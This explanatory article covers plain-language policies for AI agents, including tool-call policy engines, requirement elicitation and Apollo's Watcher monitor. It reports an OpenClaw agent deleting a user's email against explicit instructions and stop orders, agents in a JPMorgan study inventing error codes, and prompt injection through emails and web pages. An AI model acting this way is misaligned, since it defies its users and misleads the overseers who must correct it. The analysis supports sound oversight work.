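# Writing policies for AI agents in plain language, and why organisations struggle to say what they want

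## What a written policy for an AI agent is and where it takes effect

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often many in a row and with little human supervision. A policy for an agent is a set of statements about what it may, must or must not do. For example, an agent may refund a customer up to a certain sum but must never delete an account. Companies have long written such policies for their staff, and products now on the market accept policies for agents in ordinary English and apply them to what the agents do. How well this works depends a good deal on which part of the system receives the text.

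On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an agent had started deleting her email against her instructions. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that, according to Krebs on Security (2026), runs on the user's own computer and is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life. Yue had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). She twice ordered it to stop, in different words (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*), and finally ran to the machine and killed the processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*,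 reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt.

The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thinks the real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window holds the user's instructions along with every email the agent opens. When it fills up, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. She thinks that summary left out her instruction. She was not sure this fully explained the difference, because she had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files and thought she might have missed one.

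Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-enacted the episode. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, told it to suggest deletions without acting on them, and ran 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, and it deleted email in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions out of 100, so lost text explains most, but not all, of the failures in this experiment.

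### Tool calls as the point of control

A language model by itself only produces text. To delete an email, the model has to output a request, known as a tool call, in a set format, such as delete_email with a message's identifier. An ordinary program outside the model then has to carry it out. The tool schema is the machine-readable list of an agent's tools, the arguments they take and the values they return. A shop's customer service agent might have lookup_order, which takes an order number and returns the order's details, and issue_refund, which takes an order number, an order date and an amount.

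*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by two scientists at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, argues that the controls belong here, between the model's output and the tools. Nobody can guarantee in advance what the model will output, and the model does not reliably separate commands from data, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email that the agent opens (prompt injection). AWS sells a product that does this checking, so the post is partly an advertisement, but its argument fits Yue's inbox well. Her agent only had to make suggestions, so it needed to list and read messages but not delete them. A program outside the agent that refused every delete_email call would have kept refusing them regardless of what the summary left out, because the rule would not have been in the text that the software summarised.

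Yue's instruction to delete only after she approved is harder to enforce, because a rule that checks one tool call at a time cannot take into account an approval she gave ten minutes earlier. AWS's product documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a rule language called Dogwood whose conditions can refer to earlier events in the same session, such as someone approving a transfer before the agent makes it. The program that enforces the rule must then receive the approval as a recorded event, not only as a sentence in the chat.

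### Three places where prose can take effect

The easiest place to put a policy is in the agent's instructions, which can be in the system prompt (the developer's standing text at the start of every conversation), the chat itself, or a memory file that the agent loads. The agent's model then decides whether the policy allows an action while doing the rest of its work, and it may answer the same request differently each time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agent followed the restated instruction in 87 sessions and broke it in 13. A memory file survives compaction, and OpenClaw wrote Yue's request into one after the event, describing it as a hard rule, but the model still decides how much weight to give it. Instructions remain the natural place for rules about anything that never appears in a tool call, such as the tone of a reply.

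A company can also give the policy to a second model, a judge, which decides whether a proposed action is compatible with it. The judge does not need the agent's long conversation in its context, so there is less other text to distract it from the policy. It can also work with a phrase like "unusually large", which no program could evaluate as written. But because the judge is a language model, its verdict may change from one run to the next. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) notes that grades given by such models are not always right, and its own system confines the judge to comparing one rule with one sentence.

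The remaining option is a policy engine, a program outside the agent that checks each tool call against formal rules, which are policy statements in a language that a program can evaluate the same way every time. Someone, or more often a language model, has to translate the prose policy into these rules beforehand, and a person can approve them before the engine applies them. Identical requests then get identical answers, as long as every input to the rule is the same, including the date. A refund that passes on day 89 can fail on day 91.

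This consistency has limits. An engine applies a mistranslated rule as consistently as a correct one, and it checks only the traffic that passes through it. AWS's engine sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it would miss requests that the agent sent to the same database by another route. Rule engines are also not fully separate from judge models. A Dogwood rule can base its decision on a score from an outside service, such as how much a message resembles an attack, and that score may come from a model even though the rule itself is fixed.

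### Permit, forbid and default deny

Cedar, the open-source language behind AWS's engine, has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. The engine allows a request exactly when at least one permit matches it and no forbid does (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026, *AutoCedar*). It therefore denies any request that no rule matches, which is called default deny, and a forbid overrides any permit that matches the same request. The order of the rules makes no difference.

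AWS illustrates this with refunds. In plain words, one rule permits a refund when the amount is under $500, and another forbids a refund when the order is more than 90 days old. Applied to the shop's agent, they give these results:

| Tool call | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue_refund, $120, order 10 days old | yes | no | allowed |
| issue_refund, $120, order 120 days old | yes | yes | refused, because the forbid wins |
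| issue_refund, $620, order 10 days old | no | no | refused, because nothing permits it |
| issue_refund, $500, order 10 days old | no | no | refused, because $500 is not under $500 |
| delete_customer | no | no | refused, because nothing permits it |

Under default deny, the engine refuses any action that no rule permits, so it blocks delete_customer even if nobody thought to forbid it. This is useful for agents, which can find routes to a goal that the rule-writer never imagined. The drawback is that a forgotten permit stops legitimate work (a false block), though people tend to complain when that happens. If the system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten restriction lets the agent through and may go unnoticed.

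People who write rules need to know which convention applies, and often nobody tells them. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023), a review of 49 publications on writing and generating access rules, describes a user study by Brostoff and colleagues in which the interface did not make default deny clear, and participants wrote explicit deny rules that had no effect. Such redundant rules are harmless, but a forbid rule that is too broad can block what another rule was meant to permit. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they leave gold customers with no refunds.

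Whether the refund rules work also depends on where their facts come from. In AWS's version, the order date is an argument of the tool call, so the agent's model fills it in. If the model supplies a wrong but recent date, the 90-day rule allows the refund. In AWS's discount example, the customer's membership tier comes from the login token, so the model cannot alter it.

### From SPARCLE to AgentCore

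Researchers were working on turning written rules into enforceable ones long before AI agents. *Natural-Language Processing Support* describes a prototype at the US Naval Postgraduate School that parsed 99 of the school's security policy statements with 96% accuracy. The best-known early system is IBM's SPARCLE (Server Privacy ARchitecture and CapabiLity Enablement). *Usable Privacy and Security For Personal Information Management* is its developers' account of the project. They collected requirements from customers in North America, Europe and Asia in 2003 and tested mock-ups with no working code in 2004. By 2005 they had a working prototype that parsed privacy rules written in English and turned them into XML, a structured format that an enforcement program could use.

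SPARCLE's parser, as Jayasundara and colleagues describe it in their review, first marked the hard parts of a sentence (conditions, obligations and purposes), then the categories of user and data, and last the actions. It did well as long as policy writers kept to the sentence forms the grammar expected. On such restricted English, the review gives the method an F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious extractions, of 0.96. The best score listed for dependency parsing, which copes with freer sentences, is 0.57. Members of the SPARCLE team also tested an editor that highlighted the parts of a rule as people typed. In *Evaluating Assistance of Natural Language Policy Authoring*, Vaniea, Karat and colleagues report that participants liked the editor but wrote no more accurately with it.

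Later researchers tried to extract rules from documents that weren't written for a parser. Xiao and colleagues looked for four grammatical patterns, including "can view" and "is able to read". Slankas and colleagues later found that only 34.4% of the sentences in their own collection fitted any of the four. By 2023 machine learning had replaced many of the hand-written patterns, but Jayasundara and colleagues concluded that no existing system was reliable enough to run without a human expert checking its output. Language models have since come closer to that reliability. Habib and colleagues report rules faithful to their source for 95.7% of 714 sentences.

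Commercial products came with agents. With AWS's policy engine, an administrator describes in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions, and the product drafts the Cedar rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview on 2 December 2025. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the general release on 3 March 2026, eight days after Yue's post. OpenClaw moved in a similar direction, and by October 2026 the documentation menu beside the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* listed a page called "Policy as code".

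It is not settled whether fixed rules suit agents at all. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, began a research project on the question in September 2026. Its announcement, *Machine-readable governance*, points out that an agent can switch within seconds from reading a file to querying a database, and that whether a use of data is acceptable may depend on what the agent is trying to do at the time.

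### Who is involved, and who knows what

Yue chose the product, set the rule, configured the machine and owned the email. In a company, these jobs usually fall to different people. The buyer, perhaps a head of department, picks the product and wants assurance that agents will stay within bounds. A compliance or security officer owns the rules and answers for them to auditors. An engineer connects the agent to its tools. The end user is the customer or employee who makes requests of the agent, and who mostly encounters the policy when the agent refuses one. When something goes wrong, it may not be obvious which of them is responsible. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford raised Yue's case at an industry congress and warned of companies that blame the algorithm.

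Plain-language products are meant mainly for the people who own the rules. In its March announcement, AWS promises that security, compliance and operations teams can define the limits without modifying the agent's code. Those teams still need to know something about the software. A compliance officer knows that the shop gives no refunds after 90 days, and probably knows why, but has no particular reason to know that the agent fills in the order date itself, or what the refund tool is called. The engineer knows both of those things, but may have no idea whether the 90 days run from the order or the delivery, or whether a manager can make an exception.

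SPARCLE's developers listed mapping rule elements to data fields and applications among their remaining challenges. A parser cannot do this from the sentence alone. Brostoff and colleagues saw a related difficulty in novice administrators, who misjudged how much a term covered. Jayasundara and colleagues illustrate this with a policy author who writes "records" in a rule for doctors but means "patient's records", and so gives doctors access to every record in the system.

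Software can close part of the gap. AWS's product checks each drafted rule against the tool schema and rejects any that names a tool or argument that does not exist. It cannot detect that two tools do the same job. Suppose an engineer has permitted a separate issue_store_credit tool for goodwill gestures. The officer's 90-day rule covers only issue_refund, so it would pass every check, but the agent could still give a customer with a 120-day-old order the full price back as credit.

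## Finding out what the organisation wants, and why it is hard to say

A common claim is that organisations buying AI agents ask for a policy of their own and then cannot supply one. On this view, they can say that the agent must be careful with sensitive data or reasonable about refunds, but not which data or which refunds. If that is right, better software for translating prose into rules will help them little, because they have nothing definite to translate. If they do know what they want, and lack only the software or the authority to put it into effect, such software would solve much of the problem.

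### Why a wish is hard to turn into a rule

People can often judge a case without being able to state the standard they apply. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *AlphaEval* when they asked companies for real tasks on which to test agents. A clinical-data company said it needed Word documents converted to JSON, a structured data format, but when its staff demonstrated the work, it involved four linked reasoning steps, from identifying the phase of a trial to checking the result against a set of constraints. Practitioners at these companies left requirements out of their written descriptions because they thought them obvious. The same difficulty may help explain a result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In an experiment with 113 people, those who set rules in advance blocked less overreach by an agent than those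 who judged each action as it came up.

Many written rules also work only because staff use their discretion. One of the *AlphaEval* tasks came from a startup accelerator choosing interns. Its criteria included at least one internship longer than three months, which anyone can check, and "passion for cutting-edge technology", which takes a recruiter's judgement. The accelerator had never needed to write down what such passion looks like in a CV. Lu and colleagues scored the agents' choices against the accelerator's actual interview decisions.

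Some terms seem clear until two people define them. In Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024), *Policy Maps*, two practitioners at Apple each wrote a rule about bullying. One defined it as abusive content directed at an individual to make them feel bad, the other as content that affects the user's mental health. A message about a death in the family fits the second definition but not the first. "Sensitive" has the same problem. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* had to reduce it to customers in three risk tiers for a demonstration banking agent: high net worth, VIP and restricted. A program can check that definition, but choosing it is a decision that a privacy officer might well object to if they think every customer's balance is sensitive.

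Departments may each know what they want but want different things. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, describes one consequence. Companies commonly tell an agent to stay in character, to withhold certain data and not to send users elsewhere. These instructions could easily come from marketing, security and customer service respectively. When a system behind the agent fails, there may be no honest answer that obeys all three, and the agents in the study made things up, such as error codes. Lu and colleagues saw much the same in purchasing tasks that had no solution, where most of the agents' responses offered a "best effort" answer and did not report the conflict. If departments leave a disagreement unsettled, the agent may therefore never tell them about it.

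Agents also do things for which an organisation has no precedent. In the study *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), lawyers drafting rules for a chatbot started from the idea that the rules should reflect professional practice. Some then pointed out that lawyers' rules of professional responsibility do not bind non-lawyers, let alone software. Another added that if those rules did apply, the model could not even begin to suggest answers. A shop faces a smaller version of this problem. It may let clerks give unhappy customers a little store credit at their discretion, knowing that a clerk deals with a few dozen people a day. That practice gives it no guidance on an agent that could do the same for thousands of customers overnight.

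Each of these problems needs a different fix. Someone can define an undefined term in ten minutes, but settling a conflict between departments takes a person with authority over both, and drawing out unspoken knowledge takes examples.

### What examples bring out

From January to April 2024, OpenAI held 19 online workshops with nine mental-health experts, eight of whom had doctorates in clinical psychology. The experts wrote rules for how a model should respond to people who ask about their mental health. They sorted sample questions into categories, then proposed, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet. Feng and colleagues attended throughout the 15 weeks, ran some of the sessions, and made four main observations.

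The experts could not see what their rules did, because they had no model that followed the draft. For example, they barred the model from playing down a user's feelings because they thought clinicians can sometimes do this helpfully but a model would struggle to tell when. They never found out whether the rule worked. One expert said that a rule that seems good may have unexpected consequences. The experts could have tried their drafts on a public chatbot at any time, but the researchers never saw any of them do so.

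The experts spent a lot of time on wording. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same workshops, quotes one who said that naming the themes was "taking up the bulk of our time". The researchers thought a language model could polish the wording later, as long as the experts had supplied the substance. That seems right for a first draft, but leaving the wording to a model is riskier when a policy engine will apply the rule, as the refund of exactly $500 showed.

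Sample conversations helped the experts a great deal. After reading a message from someone with dark thoughts, one expert said the model should ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. A second proposed asking the person to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, and a third wanted the model to ask what the person could afford before suggesting a therapist. Another expert kept seeing the same mistake in the model's answers and concluded that it needed a rule. The experts also valued working at the same time, because colleagues raised points they had not thought of and the group could settle many disagreements immediately.

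Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, an editor in which a group drafts a policy next to a set of sample conversations and can see how a model that follows the draft would answer each one. They tested it with eight groups totalling 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law. Each group spent 25 minutes on one part of a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes on another part with a simpler editor. The simpler editor also had a chatbot that followed the draft, but no built-in sample conversations and no checklist of what makes a good policy.

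The researchers judged 40 of the statements the groups wrote with PolicyPad (51.9%) to be novel, compared with 10 (18.2%) of those written with the simpler editor. A novel statement was one that added something to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies and to principles from an earlier study with lawyers. Many of the novel statements concerned when the model should hand over to a person. One group of lawyers wanted the model to explain what users can do but refer them to a lawyer for what they should do. Another wanted it to find out the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer.

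The result is weaker evidence for using examples than it first appears. Experts from other groups rated policies from the two editors about equally, both for the importance of the content and for how far they agreed with it. Groups with the simpler editor could also ask for the opening messages of the sample conversations in a separate document, so the test did not compare having examples with having none. In PolicyPad, but not in the other editor, a language model proposed a matching rule when a group corrected one of the model's answers. The groups accepted every proposal, so some of the novelty may have come from the software.

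Lam and colleagues looked for omissions in existing rules. They recruited 12 people at Apple who worked on the safety of AI features, and gave them an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages. The participants first spent five minutes looking for gaps in a list of harm categories that all of them had seen at work. Eight drew on incidents they remembered. Four thought the list was comprehensive and found no gaps. All 12 then explored 400 messages and summaries on a map that placed similar ones close together, and each found gaps they had not mentioned before.

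The participants wrote 24 policies in the hour-long sessions. In one, about threats, the participant wanted the feature to show the summary with a warning, because blocking summaries of violent messages would hide a threat from the person who most needs to know about it. Another participant wanted to allow mentions of death but leave out graphic detail. People tend to notice exceptions like these only when they picture a real recipient.

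The map always came after the list, so the extra time may account for some of the extra gaps. The participants also had less than a year's experience of this kind of work on average. Still, they defined 31 categories of their own, such as animal cruelty or messages to a child, and 28 of these were distinct ideas. The instructions encouraged this variety by asking for personal views and not the company's. Even so, an organisation that asks only one expert is likely to miss a lot.

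Both studies concern what a model writes, not which tools an agent may call. Rules about tool calls may be easier to state than rules about writing a tactful reply, because they can refer to specifics such as the amount and date of a refund, but their exceptions are probably just as hard to foresee.

### Standards that change during the work

Looking at examples can also change what people want. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They asked nine practitioners to set up automatic checks on a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade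 outputs but need to grade outputs to find their criteria.

People can mean different things by the same short criterion. All nine participants wanted no entities with hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore anything written as a hashtag, so that a tweet with #Nike would not yield Nike. Another wanted Nike in the output without the symbol. Neither could have discovered this difference by rereading the criterion. The software gave both participants the same check, which looked for the hash character and suited only the second.

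Later studies have found similar revisions, but it is less clear what the revisions mean. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both domain experts and lay users refined and added criteria after they saw outputs. The paper raises the question of whether they were changing their standards or only reacting to those particular outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats that question as more or less settled and presents a scoring tool built on the assumption that people discover their criteria as they review outputs.

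In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Individual ratings changed a lot, with a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But the average rose by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance, and the researchers gave about the same weight to qualities such as originality and clarity both times. So some of what looks like a changing standard may be ordinary inconsistency. Judgements of refunds may well be steadier, though, because a refund is easier to judge than a research idea.

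For a policy, it matters whether standards loosen or rise. Two of Shankar's participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. That does little harm in a list of names. But suppose a compliance officer sees an agent send customers' addresses to suppliers in a third of its sessions, and decides that this must be normal. The officer is then fitting the policy to the agent's behaviour. If the officer instead learns that one supplier delivers straight to customers and needs their addresses, there is a reason to allow the sharing besides how often it happens. By contrast, several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues raised their standards as the agents improved.

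### From cases to a rule

These findings suggest a procedure, although none of the studies tested it as a whole. The organisation collects cases, has several people judge them separately, examines where they disagree, writes a rule, and tests the rule on cases that were not used to write it.

Interviews are the more traditional method. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Axetorn and colleagues interviewed six employees in different roles to work out what would make an HR chatbot trustworthy, then refined the results with five AI experts. Interviews are good for finding out who has a stake in a policy and for collecting awkward cases, but people leave out what seems obvious to them, and an outside interviewer may not know to ask about it. Using a language model as the interviewer does not yet solve this. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) cites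 a test of six models in which free-form conversation often failed to bring out unstated requirements and early questions tended to be generic.

The judges work separately because Feng and colleagues noticed that participants in the PolicyPad sessions tended to agree with one another and rarely pushed back, perhaps out of politeness. This is likely to be worse in a company, where one judge may be another's boss. The discussion, which the experts found very useful, can come afterwards.

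Take the shop from the previous section, whose agent may not refund orders more than 90 days old. Customers have complained, and the head of customer service now wants the agent to "be reasonable about late refunds". The compliance officer picks some requests from past support tickets, choosing ones that staff argued about as well as ordinary ones. Three people mark each request without seeing the others' answers:

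| Request | Customer service | Finance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, ordered 95 days ago, delivered 84 days ago | refund | refuse | refund |
| $80, delivered 117 days ago, customer changed their mind | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| $60 kettle, delivered 130 days ago, stopped working | refund | refuse | refund |
| $450, delivered 100 days ago, customer says a clerk promised a refund | refund | refuse | ask a manager |
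| $30, delivered 92 days ago, customer for ten years | refund | refuse | refuse |

They all give the same answer only about the customer who changed their mind. The other four requests divide them for different reasons.

Finance refused the order from 95 days ago because it counts from the order date, while the others count from delivery. Once they notice this, they quickly agree to count from delivery, since customers cannot inspect goods before they arrive. In the kettle case, two of them assumed that the shop's one-year guarantee overrides the 90-day limit, and thought this too obvious to mention. Finance handles guarantee claims separately and did not think of this as a refund. The clerk's promise depends on a fact the agent cannot check, so they all accept the compliance officer's answer.

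The ten-year customer's request is harder to resolve. Everyone understands it the same way, but customer service wants to keep a loyal customer and finance does not want people to learn that the limit can be exceeded. Rewording the policy will not settle this disagreement, so the managing director has to choose, and decides against exceptions for loyalty.

The compliance officer can now write a draft:

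> The agent may refund a purchase of less than $500 within 90 days of delivery. After 90 days it must not give a refund. It must pass reports of faulty goods to the guarantee team. It must send a manager any claim that staff promised a refund. How long someone has been a customer makes no difference.

Next they try the draft on new requests. One order came in two parcels, which arrived 95 and 70 days ago. Another customer wrote on day 88, but the agent only got to the message on day 91. The draft doesn't settle either case, so they change it to count the days from the delivery of the item in question to the day the customer first asked. If a later batch produces a result that all three reject, the rule contains a mistake. If the three disagree again, they have found another decision that someone needs to make.

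It is unclear how many cases are enough. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The PolicyPad groups had five conversations for each task, and the companies in *AlphaEval* went through three or four rounds of revision. None of these numbers came from testing how many would be enough. A sensible time to stop is when a new batch of cases no longer changes the rule. Past tickets will contain few examples of the worst things an agent could do, because no clerk ever did them, so someone has to invent those cases.

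The shop needed three people and a director to settle one sentence about refunds, and not every tool justifies that much effort. The work makes most sense where mistakes are expensive or staff already disagree. For other tools, a vendor's presets may be enough.

### What is known about buyers

Few of the people in these studies were buyers. They were clinicians, lawyers, safety specialists and developers, and most spent an hour or two on a task that researchers had set. Their difficulties show that expertise does not make rules easy to write. A buyer may do better because it knows its own business, or worse because nobody there has written rules for software before.

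*AlphaEval* comes closest to observing companies that have to say what they want. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly, and found that requirements were rarely well specified at the start and emerged through conversation. But the companies were describing what work an agent should do and how to judge its results, not what it must never do. The researchers also chose companies that were willing to take part in this process, so these companies are probably better than average at explaining what they want.

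The same paper includes a survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, of 27 companies that make AI products, all connected to one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and another nine relied on a small set of good examples and manual inspection. This suggests that companies that sell AI products are not always much better at stating standards than their customers, though the sample is small and only about half of the invited companies replied.

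For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted 20 sets of interviews with people who build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in pilot or production. The most common problem was reliability, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. They may have done so because the standards existed only in people's heads, or equally because nobody had built a suitable test, which is closer to the researchers' own explanation.

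Larger surveys show that many organisations lack policies, but not why. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security and related fields, and found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. ISACA is a professional body, so it has less to gain from an alarming figure than a software vendor does, although it sells training. An AI policy may also cover what employees can type into a chatbot in detail without covering which refunds an agent can give.

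Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell related products or services. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, reports that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack mature governance for agents. Its definition of mature governance includes live monitoring and audit trails as well as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, so the figure may include firms that know exactly what those limits are. Okta sells access-control software, and its *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) finds that policies on using AI are less clear than leaders believe. The security company Token Security paid for Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which reports frequent incidents with agents. The numbers may still be accurate, but these companies benefit if buyers feel unprepared, and they have little reason to ask whether a buyer could have written a good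 policy unaided.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports independent interviews with senior managers responsible for AI risk in critical infrastructure. The interviews were about staff who use AI tools without permission, not about how the managers would word a rule.

A rival explanation is that buyers know what they want well enough but cannot put it into effect. Microsoft says that customers who build agents consistently ask how to turn a requirement into working controls, and that writing the requirement "is often the easy part". Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it offers tools for the hard part, but there is better evidence. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the written requirements in three benchmarks for agents. Simple checks outside the model could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements within the paper's scope, or 74%. Yet the benchmarks'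 own software often failed to enforce even basic, well-known requirements, such as that an agent cannot cancel a flight that has already flown. However, the benchmarks contain only requirements that someone managed to write down, and a language model wrote one of the three sets, so the 74% does not measure how often organisations manage to write down what they want.

Other sources point to a lack of guidance or authority. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on the security of agents, many respondents wanted the government to provide implementation guidance and promote standards, according to Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. KPMG, another consultancy, argues that firms expand their use of agents faster than they decide who is responsible for the results. In such a firm, the compliance officer might have a good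 refund policy in mind but no power to impose it on customer service.

The experiments fit this explanation only in part. All 12 of the Apple practitioners found it easier to spot gaps with the map than in their normal work, so a lack of tools had been holding them back. But the map also led them to gaps they had missed, and Shankar's participants kept changing their criteria even with good software. This suggests that people in both studies had not known exactly what they wanted.

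A buyer can find out which explanation applies to it by looking at how its staff judge a set of cases. If they agree and give clear reasons, the buyer knows what it wants and mostly needs an engineer. If each department is consistent but the departments contradict one another, it needs someone to settle the disagreement. If the same person treats two similar cases differently and cannot say why, it is too early to write a policy.

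## Starting from default settings or from a blank page

An agent needs some policy on its first day, even if the organisation has settled the rules for only one or two tools. The organisation can start from a blank page, with software that refuses everything until someone permits it or allows everything until someone forbids it. It can use default settings, a policy the vendor supplies that applies until the organisation changes it. Or it can record what an agent already does and have software infer rules from the records.

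| Start | Work before first use | Likely gaps | Likely false blocks | Who answers for a case nobody considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page, everything denied | High: someone has to permit each thing the agent needs | Misuse of permitted tools | Any legitimate task the rule-writer forgot | The rule-writer, usually after a complaint |
| Blank page, everything allowed | Almost none | Any harm that nobody thought to forbid | None at first | Whoever switched the agent on, usually after damage |
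| Vendor's preset | Low: pick a level and describe local systems | Harms peculiar to the business | Normal local practice that would be alarming elsewhere | The customer, although the vendor made the choice |
| Rules inferred from logs | Medium: record sessions, then review the rules | Bad habits already in the logs | Rare tasks missing from the logs | Whoever approved the inferred rules, if anyone did |

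The shop's refund agent has few tools, so denying everything at first is practical. A compliance officer and an engineer could write the permits in an afternoon. Starting this way is much harder for an agent that does open-ended work. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may discover which file or tool it needs only after seeing some intermediate results, so its plan is often incomplete when someone grants it permissions. The first list of permits will therefore probably be too short. AWS tells customers who write their own access policies that they must also create a process for requesting more permissions. If that process is slow, people will be tempted to ask for one very broad permit.

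Some products instead start with broad access. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode allows everything inside the project folder by default. It asks the user for approval only in a few situations, such as before the agent leaves that folder or reads a file that typically holds passwords. Companies do the same with their own staff. AWS has heard from customers that administrators may grant broad access at the start of a project to encourage innovation. That is reasonable for a week's trial on copied data, but nothing forces the trial to end, and the broad access can easily remain in place once real use begins.

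### How Watcher's defaults work

Vendors of presets argue that customers shouldn't have to choose between these two. Rubrik, a data-security company, says enterprises shouldn't need to design a whole governance practice before deploying their first agent, and supplies "day one" policies they can switch on immediately. One blocks every action that writes, deletes or modifies anything. This is a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it would stop the shop's agent from giving any refunds.

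The AI safety company Apollo Research offers more adjustable defaults in Watcher, its monitor for coding agents. Watcher checks each action that an agent such as Claude Code or Codex proposes and stops the dangerous ones before they run, according to the company's *Announcing Watcher Live*. Customers can choose a conservative, moderate or permissive preset. Most start with moderate and then tighten or relax particular rules, according to the company's product overview, *Watcher*.

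An action goes through up to three stages. First, fixed rules check the name of the tool and the text of the command for patterns. The product comes with about 60 of these rules. A rule can approve the action, refuse it or send it straight to a person, and the rules normally approve reading a file, for example. If no rule decides, a cheap, fast language model scores the action and passes anything that looks risky to a stronger, more expensive model, which makes the decision. The stronger model receives more of the session's history, the cheap model's assessment and the developer's recent decisions.

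Out of every 1,000 actions in Apollo's own traffic, the fixed rules settle about 550, and the cheap model approves about 390 and escalates about 60 to the stronger model, which lets nearly all of them through. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions end up blocked. The stronger model mostly corrects false alarms, so Apollo can use a cheap model that errs on the side of suspicion without constantly interrupting developers.

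Both models score severity from 1 to 10. Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that allowing the action would cause or reveal. The models consider, among other things, whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and how easily someone could undo it. Under Apollo's scale, actions that score 1 to 3 should never be blocked and those that score 9 or 10 always should. The customer chooses a threshold between those ranges, which defaults to 6. According to Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the reason for using scores is that they let the user decide how much risk is acceptable. If a monitor returns only "safe" or "dangerous", its maker has already made that decision.

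### One package installation at two thresholds

Suppose one of the shop's web developers asks a coding agent to fix the way the site displays delivery dates. The agent wants to install a package, a piece of ready-made code from a public collection. Packages save a lot of work, but attackers sometimes hide malicious code in them. A fixed rule would have to allow or refuse the command without knowing why the agent wants the package, so Apollo leaves most such decisions to the models. Its scale gives different scores to what may be exactly the same command:

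| Situation | Score | Strict threshold (4) | Permissive threshold (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known package that the task clearly needs | 2 | runs | runs |
| Well-known package that the task did not call for by name | 3 | runs | runs |
| Unapproved package, on a machine with a stated list of approved ones | 4 | stopped | runs |
| Package that a web page has apparently tricked the agent into installing | about 8 | stopped | stopped |

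The first three scores are Apollo's own examples. The last follows from its general description of an 8, which covers agents that an attacker has plausibly hijacked.

The third row is awkward for a company that forbids unapproved packages. The default threshold is 6, so an action that scores 4 would go ahead. The company could lower the threshold to 4, but Watcher would then also stop other actions at that level, such as an agent reading team files that it doesn't need. It would have to lower the threshold for both models, because otherwise the cheap model would approve the installation before it reached the stronger one. A fixed rule that sends every installation to a person would be simpler, but it would lead to some unnecessary questions.

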